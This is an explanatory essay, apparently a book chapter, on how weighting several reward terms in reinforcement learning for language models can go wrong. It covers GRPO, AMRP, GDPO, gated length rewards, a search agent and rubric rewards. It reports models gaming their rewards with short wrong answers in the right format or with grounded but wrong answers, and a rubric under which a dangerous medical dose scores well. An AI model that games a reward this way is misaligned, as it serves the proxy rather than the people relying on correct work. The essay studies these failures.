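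Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the total, from format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and soon most were wrong answers in the right format and within the length limit.

The length term rewards a 500-token response no more than a 2,700-token one. But short responses earn the length and format points more reliably, because a response that reaches the limit loses the length point and usually lacks its closing tags. Suppose long reasoning finishes within the limit 60 per cent of the time, and finished responses are always correctly formatted and are right 80 per cent of the time. If unfinished responses earn nothing, long reasoning earns 0.6 × 2.8, or 1.68, on average. A quick guess that is right 5 per cent of the time earns more, 2.05 on average,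 although long reasoning solves 48 per cent of the problems.

### Different profiles with the same total

Yuan and colleagues call the list of a response's scores its reward profile. They use the term "profile aliasing" for the loss of information described earlier, in which different profiles have the same total. Three scores of 0 or 1 can form eight profiles but only four totals. For example, if both responses are within the length limit, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format each total 2.

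Aliasing cannot explain the whole collapse, because a response that satisfies all three terms earns a total reward of 3, which is still more than the shortcut earns. If one response in a group of eight does this and the other seven take the shortcut, the correct one has an advantage of +2.65. But many groups have no correct response to reinforce. If all problems were equally hard, 9 per cent of groups would lack one at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47 per cent would at 0.090. Yuan and colleagues use the term shortcut lock-in for this process, in which the policy has fewer correct answers to learn from as it takes the shortcut more often.

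The effective weight of accuracy was also probably below its nominal share of a third. Responses tend to earn both the format and length rewards or neither, so the two act like a single term with twice the weight. If they always agreed, accuracy varied independently of them, and all scores were 0 or 1, accuracy would account for about 17 per cent of the variance in the total, given the averages at step 35.

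### Weights that follow the scores

Yuan and colleagues' repair is Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, or AMRP, which recalculates the weights during training. For each term $i$ it tracks a running average score $\mu_i$, the spread $\sigma_i$, and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ for the mean of the $K$ averages, it computes

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \quad V_i = 1 + \lambda \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \quad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

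$$w_i = K\, \frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

where $\text{softplus}(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$, which is close to zero for very negative $x$ and close to $x$ when $x$ is large. $S_i$ is large for a term that lags behind the others, $V_i$ for one that varies a lot relative to its average, and $P_i$ for one that is falling. For mathematics they set $k_s$ and $k_p$ to 5 and $\lambda$ to 1, and updated the weights at every step.

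If we use the scores at step 40 (about 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 for each of the others) as the running averages and ignore recent changes, accuracy gets a weight of 2.87 and the other two get 0.06 each. The shortcut's reward drops from 2 to 0.13, while a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.87. For scores of 0 or 1, $V_i$ also rises as success becomes rarer, so it largely measures the same thing as $S_i$.

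The table shows averages over three test sets (MATH-500, AMC and the harder AIME). DRBO is an earlier adaptive method. One version raises the weights of terms with low scores, and the other raises the weights of terms that have recently improved.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal, fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
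| DRBO, low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, recent gains | 51.1 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, whereas training with AMRP raised it by five. But format compliance was about 24 points lower with AMRP than with equal weights. On AIME, only 42.7 per cent of the AMRP model's responses had the right format, against 93.4 per cent with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, which more often reaches the 3,000-token limit before the model can close the required tags.

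AMRP has the highest accuracy in the table but the lowest average of any trained model. That average is the original reward divided by three, so it uses the same relative weights that made the shortcut attractive. It also counts finishing in time almost twice, since the format and length scores are nearly identical after training.

On MATH-500, AMRP scored higher even by the original sum, with a total of 2.72 against 2.65 for equal weights, so training with equal weights had not found the policy that maximized its own reward. On AIME, the totals were 1.16 for AMRP and 1.94 for equal weights, so the equal-weights policy earned more of the reward it was trained on, despite being less accurate.

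Fixing the weights at 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards was not enough, giving an accuracy of 45.9 per cent. When the researchers used these values only as AMRP's starting weights, accuracy was 57.4 per cent, 3.3 points below the standard run. Because AMRP replaces its weights after the first step, most of this gap is probably chance. Removing any one of AMRP's three signals lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points, hardly more than that gap. The advantage over equal weights is much too large to attribute to chance, as accuracy stayed above 54 per cent with every AMRP setting they tried.

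The weighted sum alone did not cause the collapse either. With the same three terms and equal weights, PPO reached 54.3 per cent accuracy, 17 points more than GRPO. Even with GRPO and equal weights, the accuracy of a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, rose from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent. AMRP raised this to 18.6 per cent, with almost the same format compliance.

A similar problem appeared when Yuan and colleagues rewarded answers for correctness and for citing their sources. In one case the retrieved documents contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the model wrote a fluent, cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry that never named him. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, equal weights raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. With AMRP the scores were 77.0 and 65.3. When the terms were helpfulness,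 correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, AMRP improved on equal weights by only about half a point.

### Two responses and one advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, point out another way in which GRPO loses information. Suppose the policy writes two responses to a question, and two terms each score them 0 or 1. In one group the totals are 0 and 1. In another they are 0 and 2, so the better response satisfies both terms instead of one. It is 0.5 above the mean in the first group and 1 above it in the second, but the standard deviation also doubles, from 0.71 to 1.41. The advantages are therefore −0.71 and +0.71 both times. (Liu and colleagues divide by $n - 1$ when they calculate the standard deviation. Dividing by $n$, as in the earlier examples, gives −1 and +1 both times.)

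Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization or GDPO, normalises each term within the group, as MO-GRPO does, and then applies explicit weights:

$$A = w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2 + \dots + w_K A_K$$

It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions, so that adding terms does not make the updates larger. Before this rescaling, the better response gets +0.71 in the first group and +1.41 in the second.

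Skipping GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also distinguish the two groups. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. None of the resulting model's responses had the correct format, compared with 76.3 per cent for ordinary GRPO and 80.7 per cent for GDPO, averaged over five runs.

GDPO does not always remove profile aliasing. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one term scores three responses 1, 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's would not be, which is true for each term separately. But the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so they cancel out when the terms have equal weights. GDPO can separate responses with equal totals only when the terms do not mirror each other in this way. The following invented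 group is a case where it can.

| Invented response | Correct | Within limit | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, too long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO ranks the correct answer first because correctness is the rarer success in this group. If most of the answers were correct and few were short, it would favour the short ones. Favouring the rarer success helps with hard problems, where the policy seldom finds a right answer.

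For mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens, and trained for 500 steps with 16 responses to each question. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length score was nearly perfect within about 100 steps. Correctness dropped at first, then recovered better under GDPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 29.8 per cent of AIME problems before training, 29.4 per cent after GDPO and 23.1 per cent after GRPO.

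Wang and colleagues, who also tested the effect of false length scores, saw the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model. Over three runs, GRPO raised the average length score from 0.419 to 0.973, while correctness fell from 0.327 to 0.296. With GDPO, correctness rose to 0.448. The comparison is not clean, because the GRPO runs also included a format term and a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues add that an easy term keeps its influence under GDPO even when it has almost reached its maximum. If one response in a group of four is too long, it gets −1.73 for length, however rare such responses have become. (GDPO also failed in four runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, which the next section covers.)

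### Why a smaller weight changed little

The obvious way to protect accuracy is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and reducing the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.25. The table shows the results on AIME. "Too long" is the percentage of responses over 4,000 tokens.

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
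|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.4 | 85.6 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| 1.0 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |

Halving the length reward's weight hardly changed the number of responses over the length limit. The number clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25, and even then at least 95 per cent of responses kept to the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the reward terms. A model tends to maximise a much easier term unless its weight is small enough to make up for the difference.

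The arithmetic of the reward helps explain why. If $w$ is the weight on length, a response that goes over the limit loses $w$, so going over raises the expected reward only if the extra reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $w$. At a weight of 1 that is impossible. At 0.5 the chance has to rise by more than 50 percentage points, which is possible on few problems, and at 0.25 by more than 25 points.

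GRPO also cancels the weight completely when the answers to a question are all wrong or all right, as it did with the coefficient of the prediction bonus in the household simulation.

An easy term does not always dominate, because the scale of each term also matters. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that accuracy outweighed length even when length had the larger nominal weight. The accuracy term produced much stronger updates, and the model wrote overlong responses to avoid an accuracy score of zero.

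### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A gated reward changes the rule instead of the weight. Liu and colleagues replaced the length term with

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response has at most 4,000 tokens and the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is a hard gate because the length point is either available or not, whereas the smooth gate in the next section makes it available gradually. A short wrong answer now earns 0 instead of 1, so it no longer ties with a long correct answer, which still earns 1. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are all 0 and don't push the policy towards shorter responses.

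The gate also changes when a long response has a higher expected reward than a short one. Let $p_S$ be the chance that a short response is correct and $p_L$ the chance that a long one is. With the gate, the expected reward is $(1 + w)\,p_S$ for the short response and $p_L$ for the long one. On a hard problem with $p_S = 0.1$ and $p_L = 0.3$, the long response averages 0.3 and the short one 0.2, even at a weight of 1. Without the gate, the short response would average 0.35 and the long one 0.3, even at a weight of 0.25.

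The next table compares the ordinary length term with the gated one, both at a weight of 1. Each cell gives accuracy, then the percentage of responses that were too long.

| Test set | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6 / 26.0 | 94.1 / 0.5 | 93.2 / 2.7 | 93.9 / 0.1 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| AIME | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
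| AMC | 82.9 / 57.2 | 83.8 / 0.6 | 82.9 / 8.6 | 84.0 / 0.3 | 85.9 / 3.8 |
| Minerva | 49.8 / 41.8 | 53.2 / 0.2 | 53.2 / 2.5 | 53.8 / 0.1 | 53.4 / 1.0 |
| Olympiad | 58.2 / 60.6 | 60.2 / 1.1 | 59.1 / 10.3 | 59.7 / 0.4 | 60.8 / 6.2 |
| Average | 68.0 / 54.2 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 68.8 / 0.2 | 70.4 / 4.9 |

The gate raised GDPO's average accuracy by 1.6 points but also led to more long responses. On AIME, the gated GDPO model was more accurate than the untrained one and went over the limit far less often. With GRPO, the gate also led to more long responses, but average accuracy did not change.

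Other results from Liu and colleagues show that GRPO benefits from the gate when the weight is lower, so their conclusion that GRPO cannot turn the looser limit into better accuracy is too strong. At a weight of 0.25, gated GRPO averaged 70.6 per cent accuracy, slightly more than gated GDPO at a weight of 1, although 20.2 per cent of its responses were too long. Gated GDPO at 0.25 averaged 71.2 per cent, and 13.8 per cent of its responses were too long.

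The weight also had more effect once the gate was in place. As the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of overlong AIME responses under GRPO rose steadily from 29.2 to 51.2 per cent. Under GDPO, the share jumped from 12.3 to 31.9 per cent at the first reduction and then stayed almost the same.

Other developers use similar gates. *Think Right* (2025) gives its length reward only to responses that reach the correct answer. But a gated length reward can still reduce accuracy. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in two separate runs, with a bonus that grew continuously as correct answers became shorter. Before this training, the model solved 88.8 per cent of MATH-500 problems with 5,553 tokens per response. After 1,200 steps, the model from one run solved 84.4 per cent with 2,255 tokens, and the model from the other solved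 59.6 per cent with 591 tokens.

Lee and colleagues attribute the second result to GRPO exaggerating tiny differences in length within groups where every answer is correct. A fixed limit such as 4,000 tokens gives no further reward for shortening a response that already meets it, and methods with fixed limits were stable in their tests.

They also tried adding a length term for wrong answers. All three runs with this term collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on the bonus. They attribute the collapse to the policy learning to cut its reasoning short in groups where every answer is wrong. However, the printed reward formula subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the opposite of the length penalty they analyse. If the formula is not a misprint, their explanation does not fit those three runs.

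Their own fix keeps the gate and adjusts the size of the bonus. The bonus grows by 2 per cent at a time while accuracy holds up and shrinks by 5 per cent when accuracy drops by two points or more. The model trained this way solved 88.4 per cent of the problems with 2,134 tokens.

### Is it gaming if every term is valid?

Format rules can have loopholes. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a model that exploited a rule requiring only a pair of tags around the reasoning. Its responses rapidly grew longer while the reward stagnated. A stricter rule, which required the response to end immediately after a tagged answer, prevented this. The policy in Yuan and colleagues' experiment met the format rule and the length limit without exploiting a loophole.

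Yuan and colleagues still call the result reward hacking, and say that this kind does not require any term to be invalid. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use the name "misweighting" for a reward that measures the right qualities but gets their relative importance wrong. They tested nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, a video game and diabetes care. Only one of the four misweighted rewards led to a drop in the true reward in their main comparison, against four of the five with other faults. (Longer training on the misweighted video-game reward eventually lowered the true reward as well.)

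Equal weights were a serious misweighting for mathematics, because a wrong answer in the right format and within the length limit gets twice the reward of a correct answer that fails on both counts. Few people who want a model to solve problems would accept that, so the short wrong answers count as reward gaming in the ordinary sense. The relative weights of the terms are at fault, as they were for the cleaning robot described by Skalse and colleagues, whose proxy reward counted every room equally.

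The stricter definition mentioned earlier, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), requires that the proxy and the true reward are correlated at the start, and that the trained policy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. The correlation seems likely here, because responses that ran out of tokens often lost all three points. If accuracy is the true reward, Yuan and colleagues' Qwen model fits the definition, since its accuracy fell from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent. Their DeepSeek model does not, because its accuracy rose. Neither does Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, whose average accuracy was 68.0 per cent before GRPO and 68.3 per cent after.

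On AIME alone, that last model lost 5.2 points of accuracy, but the share of its responses over 4,000 tokens fell from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent. Someone who pays for every token might want that trade. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length in both mathematics and programming, so shortening long reasoning need not reduce accuracy, up to a point. Whether the loss on AIME counts as gaming therefore depends on how much accuracy the developer was willing to give up for shorter answers. A weight of 1 on each term is poor evidence of that if nobody worked out what trade-off the weights implied.

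## A search agent with five reward terms

A mathematics reward usually scores a finished answer. An agent that answers questions by searching also has to decide when to search, what to look for and when to stop, so developers often add reward terms for those decisions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an agent with five such terms whose accuracy fell while its training reward showed no sign of a problem. The book is one practitioner's record of training small models on one to eight GPUs.

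Verma trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by updating only a small set of added parameters. The agent could search a fixed copy of Wikipedia several times before answering. With a reward for correct answers alone, its scores had levelled off around step 2,000, below those of Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters. The agent also earned the same reward whether it looked up an answer or guessed it from memory, so Verma added four terms for behaviour.

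| Term | Sign | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, $F_1$ | + | Overlap between the answer and the known answer, from 0 to 1 |
| Grounding, $G$ | + | How far the retrieved passages contain the answer's words |
| Cost, $C$ | − | Number of searches |
| Redundancy, $D$ | − | Similarity between the agent's own queries |
| Malformed calls, $M$ | − | Search requests that the software cannot read |

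$F_1$ gives partial credit. If the known answer is "Marie Curie" and the agent writes "Curie", every word it wrote is right but half the answer is missing, and $F_1$ is 0.67. The total was a plain weighted sum:

$$R = F_1 + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M$$

Verma gives no values for the four weights on behaviour.

### Higher reward, lower accuracy

The table follows the run. Exact match is the percentage of held-out questions on which the agent's answer matched the known one.

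| Step | Training reward | Exact match | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | 26.8 | Grounding improving, searches under control |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | 19.9 | Grounding about 88 per cent, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | collapsed | poor | Responses grew until they hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | collapsed again | poor | Same failure with the limit doubled |

Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but in the table accuracy had already dropped by step 1,000. There were two failures, a gradual loss of accuracy and then a sudden breakdown. Verma first blamed the breakdown on the length limit, but that explanation failed when the breakdown happened again with the limit doubled.

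The text describes an agent that learned to search a lot, but at step 1,000 the agent made only one search per question. The formula would encourage this, because grounding is the only behaviour term that can add to the reward, and the other three can only subtract from it. An agent can easily do well on all four by searching once and answering in words from the passages, whether or not those words answer the question. Performance would suffer most on questions that need facts from two or three searches.

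### A gate that opens gradually

Verma's repair multiplies the behaviour terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + g(F_1)\,(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M), \qquad g(x) = x\,\sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $g$ is known as SiLU or Swish, and here it has no parameters to learn.

| $F_1$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g(F_1)$ | 0 | 0.052 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.468 | 0.731 |

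A completely wrong answer now earns nothing for being well grounded. A half-right answer gets about 31 per cent of the behaviour terms, and a perfect one 73 per cent. Multiplying by $F_1$ alone would give a similar gate, because the sigmoid, $\sigma$, only moves from 0.50 to 0.73 over this range.

Verma prefers this smooth gate to an all-or-nothing one, like the gate in the mathematics experiments, partly because an almost correct answer still gets some credit for good habits, which is a real advantage. Verma also argues that the smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need that because it uses only the reward's value for each finished response.

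The gate limits how much the agent can gain by trading accuracy for behaviour reward, but does not prevent the trade. An answer with an $F_1$ of 0.5 and behaviour terms that add up to +0.5 earns 0.66, more than the 0.60 earned by a better answer whose behaviour terms add up to zero. If penalties total more than 1.37, a perfect answer earns less than zero, and the agent would earn more by answering wrongly.

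### No penalty for a wasteful failure

The gate cancels the penalties for a wrong answer along with the bonus. The following attempts and their behaviour totals are invented.

| Invented attempt | $F_1$ | Behaviour terms | Plain sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, two searches | 1 | +0.10 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Right, eight searches | 1 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Wrong, one search, grounded | 0 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
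| Wrong, eight searches | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong, eight searches, some malformed | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

With the gate, the three wrong attempts earn the same reward. If every attempt in a GRPO group is wrong, the agent learns nothing from the group, however many searches it wasted. So on questions it never gets right, it has no incentive to stop searching or to fix malformed requests.

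This may be partly a good thing for searches. Suppose the agent has a 10 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one more search would add 0.05 to its penalties. Under the plain sum, the search is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than 5 percentage points. With the gate, less than half a point is enough, because the penalty applies only when the answer is right. The gate therefore encourages more searching on hard questions, which the plain sum discouraged. Consistent with this, a later agent with the gate learned to make about 2.5 searches per question on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. It solved 6.7 per cent of them, while an earlier checkpoint had solved none, although the test was small.

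Malformed requests have no such benefit. In a later chapter on agents that fill in web forms, Verma recommends penalising invalid calls, unsafe actions and loops even when the task fails, and gating only extras such as efficiency. The search agent's formula doesn't follow this advice. Verma also warns that the gate blocks almost everything if nearly all answers are wrong at the start of training, and suggests training first on examples or easier questions.

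Other search agents divide the terms differently. *LexiHorizon* (2026) keeps its penalties for malformed or repetitive runs separate from the gated term. It also rewards searching instead of penalising it. Each tool call adds 0.5 per cent of the correctness reward, up to 15 per cent at 30 calls, so a wrong answer earns no bonus. *SlimSearcher* (2026) rewards economy, but only in attempts that reach the right answer, and compares each one with the most economical successful attempt at the same question.

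### Was the form of the sum at fault?

Verma argues that the form of the sum was at fault, because each term adds reward independently of the others, and that "re-tuning just relocates the hack". A plain sum does reward a wrong answer for grounding at any positive weight. *MATCH* (2026), which trains models to call tools, makes a similar objection to ungated sums, which give a model credit for the details of a call even when it has chosen the wrong tool.

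But a reward function can give wrong answers some credit and still strongly favour right ones. If the behaviour terms can change the total by at most 0.3, a perfect answer scores at least 0.7 more than a completely wrong one. The weights determine how much accuracy the agent can give up and still increase its total reward. The return of the collapse at step 1,416 rules out the length limit as the sole cause, but it doesn't settle the question because it is equally consistent with bad weights.

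Verma also compared several versions of the reward, but describes the results without giving scores. Clip-Cov, which appears in the table, is a change to the training algorithm. It holds back updates on the small fraction of tokens where training most strongly reinforces choices that were already likely, so that the policy keeps exploring.

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Correctness alone | Collapsed with excessive searching, stopped around step 600 |
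| Plain sum, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate, without Clip-Cov | Survived, with erratic accuracy |
| Constant gate | Worst of the four |

Training with the plain sum didn't collapse this time, so the plain sum alone cannot have caused the collapse at step 1,302. The most likely difference is Clip-Cov, which this version presumably kept. Verma accepts that the gate improves training quality but isn't needed to prevent collapse, which is a weaker claim than the one about the original collapse.

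If the constant gate multiplied the behaviour terms by the same number for right and wrong answers, it was another plain sum with different weights. Its poor result would then support Verma in that changing the weights this way did not help. But it would also mean that two sums of the same form had different outcomes, so the weights did matter.

The gate lowers the average weight on behaviour. If a quarter of the answers are perfect and the rest completely wrong, the average value of the gate is 0.18. A fair test of the gate's form would compare the gate with a plain sum whose four behaviour weights are each multiplied by 0.18, but Verma doesn't report one.

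Evidence from another tool-using agent is also mixed. In *TIER* (2026), a model rewarded for calls that ran successfully learned to send most queries to a few "safe" tools and answer wrongly. Giving correctness a higher weight prevented this only if the reward also had a term for parsing, which checks calls against the tools' specifications. Verma would predict that changing the weights alone would not be enough. But the reward with the parsing term was still a weighted sum, and the full sum kept accuracy at 90 per cent or more even on tasks that needed several calls.

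### Scores after the repair

Verma reports that the gated agent scored 61.1 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, against 58.7 for the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1. It also scored slightly higher on HotpotQA, with 30.3 against 28.4. But over six sets of questions it averaged 28.2 per cent, against 33.9 for Search-R1. The largest gap was on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The agent scored 18.5 there and Search-R1 scored 43.5.

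These scores may not come from the gated agent, so the gate may have had nothing to do with them. An earlier chapter, before the five-term reward is introduced, reports the same 61.1 per cent on TriviaQA, and the same 33.3 per cent on another question set, Natural Questions, for a run in which Verma rewrote the description of the search tool. That run resumed from step 2,000, about where the agent trained on correctness alone had levelled off.

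A later agent, trained with both the gate and Clip-Cov, scored 66.7 per cent on TriviaQA and 41.7 on Natural Questions. Those tests had only about 36 questions each, so the margin of error was about plus or minus 16 points. With 500 questions, the agent scored 55.6 per cent on TriviaQA in one evaluation and 44.0 in another. Its average over all the sets was 30.8 per cent in the first and 23.1 in the second, and Verma has not found out why the results differ. The agent was the best of its family in both evaluations, but the agents in that family differed mainly in how they controlled exploration, so the ranking is little evidence of the gate's effect.

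The comparisons between rewards also seem to rest on a single run each. Verma calculates that, with the variation typical of these experiments, detecting a 5-point difference between two set-ups takes about 16 runs of each, and a 2-point difference about 99. By that standard, the evidence for the gate is anecdotal. The drop from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent is easier to interpret because it happened within one run, but a single run cannot show how often a five-term sum would fail this way.

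### Correctness without the other terms

The collapse of the run with only $F_1$ suggests that the behaviour terms helped keep the policy learning. Verma's explanation is that a single term pushes the policy in one direction, and learning stops when that term no longer provides a useful training signal. Several different terms are unlikely to stop providing one at the same time.

GRPO's formula gives this some support. If all the answers to a question are perfect, $F_1$ is the same for each and the policy learns nothing. With the behaviour terms, training still favours answers that took fewer searches or had better grounding. But the behaviour terms don't help when all the answers are completely wrong, because the gate removes them.

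The excessive searching is easier to explain, because $F_1$ alone doesn't penalize searches. Rewarding only correctness doesn't always lead to collapse. The earlier agent that levelled off around step 2,000 had trained on an exact-match reward for more than three times as long as this one. Verma credits the change from exact match to $F_1$ with stopping earlier collapses.

It is also unknown which behaviour term made the difference. Verma began removing the terms one at a time, but the run without grounding ran out of memory around step 618, and the run without the cost penalty paused around step 250. The run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

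### Four attempts at GDPO

Verma also tried to improve on the gated agent with GDPO, which in the book stands for "Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization". The book distinguishes it from NVIDIA's method with the same initials, but both methods normalise each reward term within the group before combining the terms.

| Trial | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five original terms | Failed |
| G2 | Terms for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
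| G3 | Gated strategy terms | Learned nothing, out of memory around step 213 |
| G4 | A budget based on each term's marginal value | Had learned nothing by about step 250 |

None of the four trials beat the gated reward with Clip-Cov. Verma calls this a clean negative result, but only G1 applied GDPO to the original five terms, and Verma gives no score for it. The other three changed the terms as well as the normalisation, and one of the four ended because it ran out of memory. Liu and colleagues had found GDPO better than GRPO for training models to call software tools, so the failures may be specific to this agent or its settings.

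In the trials, a jump in the number of search-and-read turns per question was a useful warning sign, coming about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a copy of the model and intervening when that number passes 1.5 times its usual level, a threshold based only on these runs.

Verma gives two reasons for the failures. The first is that the terms are correlated, so normalising them separately makes their updates conflict. This is plausible for correctness and cost, because finding the right answer often takes more searches. It is less plausible for correctness and grounding. Verma says these tend to rise together, so their updates would reinforce each other.

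The more convincing reason is that normalising made correctness no more important than the minor terms. If five normalised terms are uncorrelated and have equal weights, correctness accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in the advantage. Doubling its weight would raise that to 50 per cent. Verma doesn't say what weights the trials used, but on this explanation the problem was the balance between the terms, which depends on the weights as much as on the form of the reward.

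## Rubrics: many weighted criteria marked by a judge model

A rubric reward has a separate list of terms for each prompt, whereas Verma's search agent had the same five reward terms for every question. Each term is a weighted criterion, such as "recommends a safe dose", and a judge model decides whether the response meets it. Developers use rubrics for medical advice, creative writing and other open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer.

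Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combined the judge's verdicts with a normalised weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. They had a stronger language model write the criteria from a reference answer, about 7.5 per prompt on average, and label each one. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls 0.9. A pitfall is a common mistake, and a response earns the 0.9 by avoiding it. In GRPO this has the same effect as deducting 0.9 for making the mistake, because only the differences between responses count.

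### A dangerous dose that scores well

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis (overly acidic blood) in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

The table uses two invented responses and shortened versions of the criteria in their rubric. One response recommends the full 780 mEq, shows its working and mentions the risk of overcorrection. The other recommends only 150 mEq and explains why a partial dose is safer.

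| Criterion | Type | Weight | Full dose, detailed | Safe dose, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains the partial correction | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
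| Does not overlook the risk of a full dose | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The dangerous answer scores higher, and the pitfall doesn't prevent this because it only applies to responses that give the full dose without mentioning the risk. A strict judge would withhold the 0.7 for the calculation, since the original criterion also asks for the adjusted dose, but the dangerous answer would still get 0.55.

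An essential criterion is worth 1.0, so meeting any four optional ones, worth 1.2 together, more than offsets missing it. A complete answer earns the maximum reward of 1, but a policy that can't yet work out the right dose can raise its reward more easily by adding details it can already produce.

### One overall mark

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They compared it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole rubric with its labels and gives the response a single mark from 1 to 10. The judge can then give a low mark for a dangerous dose alone, though their prompt only tells it to consider all the criteria together.

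Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method, and the single mark gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, the model trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that had no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7 per cent. The researchers say that fixed weights give a developer more control and are easier to interpret, but can be brittle.

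A further experiment used HealthBench's own prompts for training. The model trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9 per cent, and the one trained with a judge that had a reference answer scored 31.7 per cent. Training with rubrics written from the reference answer gave 35.9 per cent, about the same as the 34.8 per cent with rubrics written by people. The importance labels made little difference, with a score of 37.2 per cent when they were included and 38.8 per cent when they were left out. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 per cent.

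GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what GPT-4o-mini gives credit for.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

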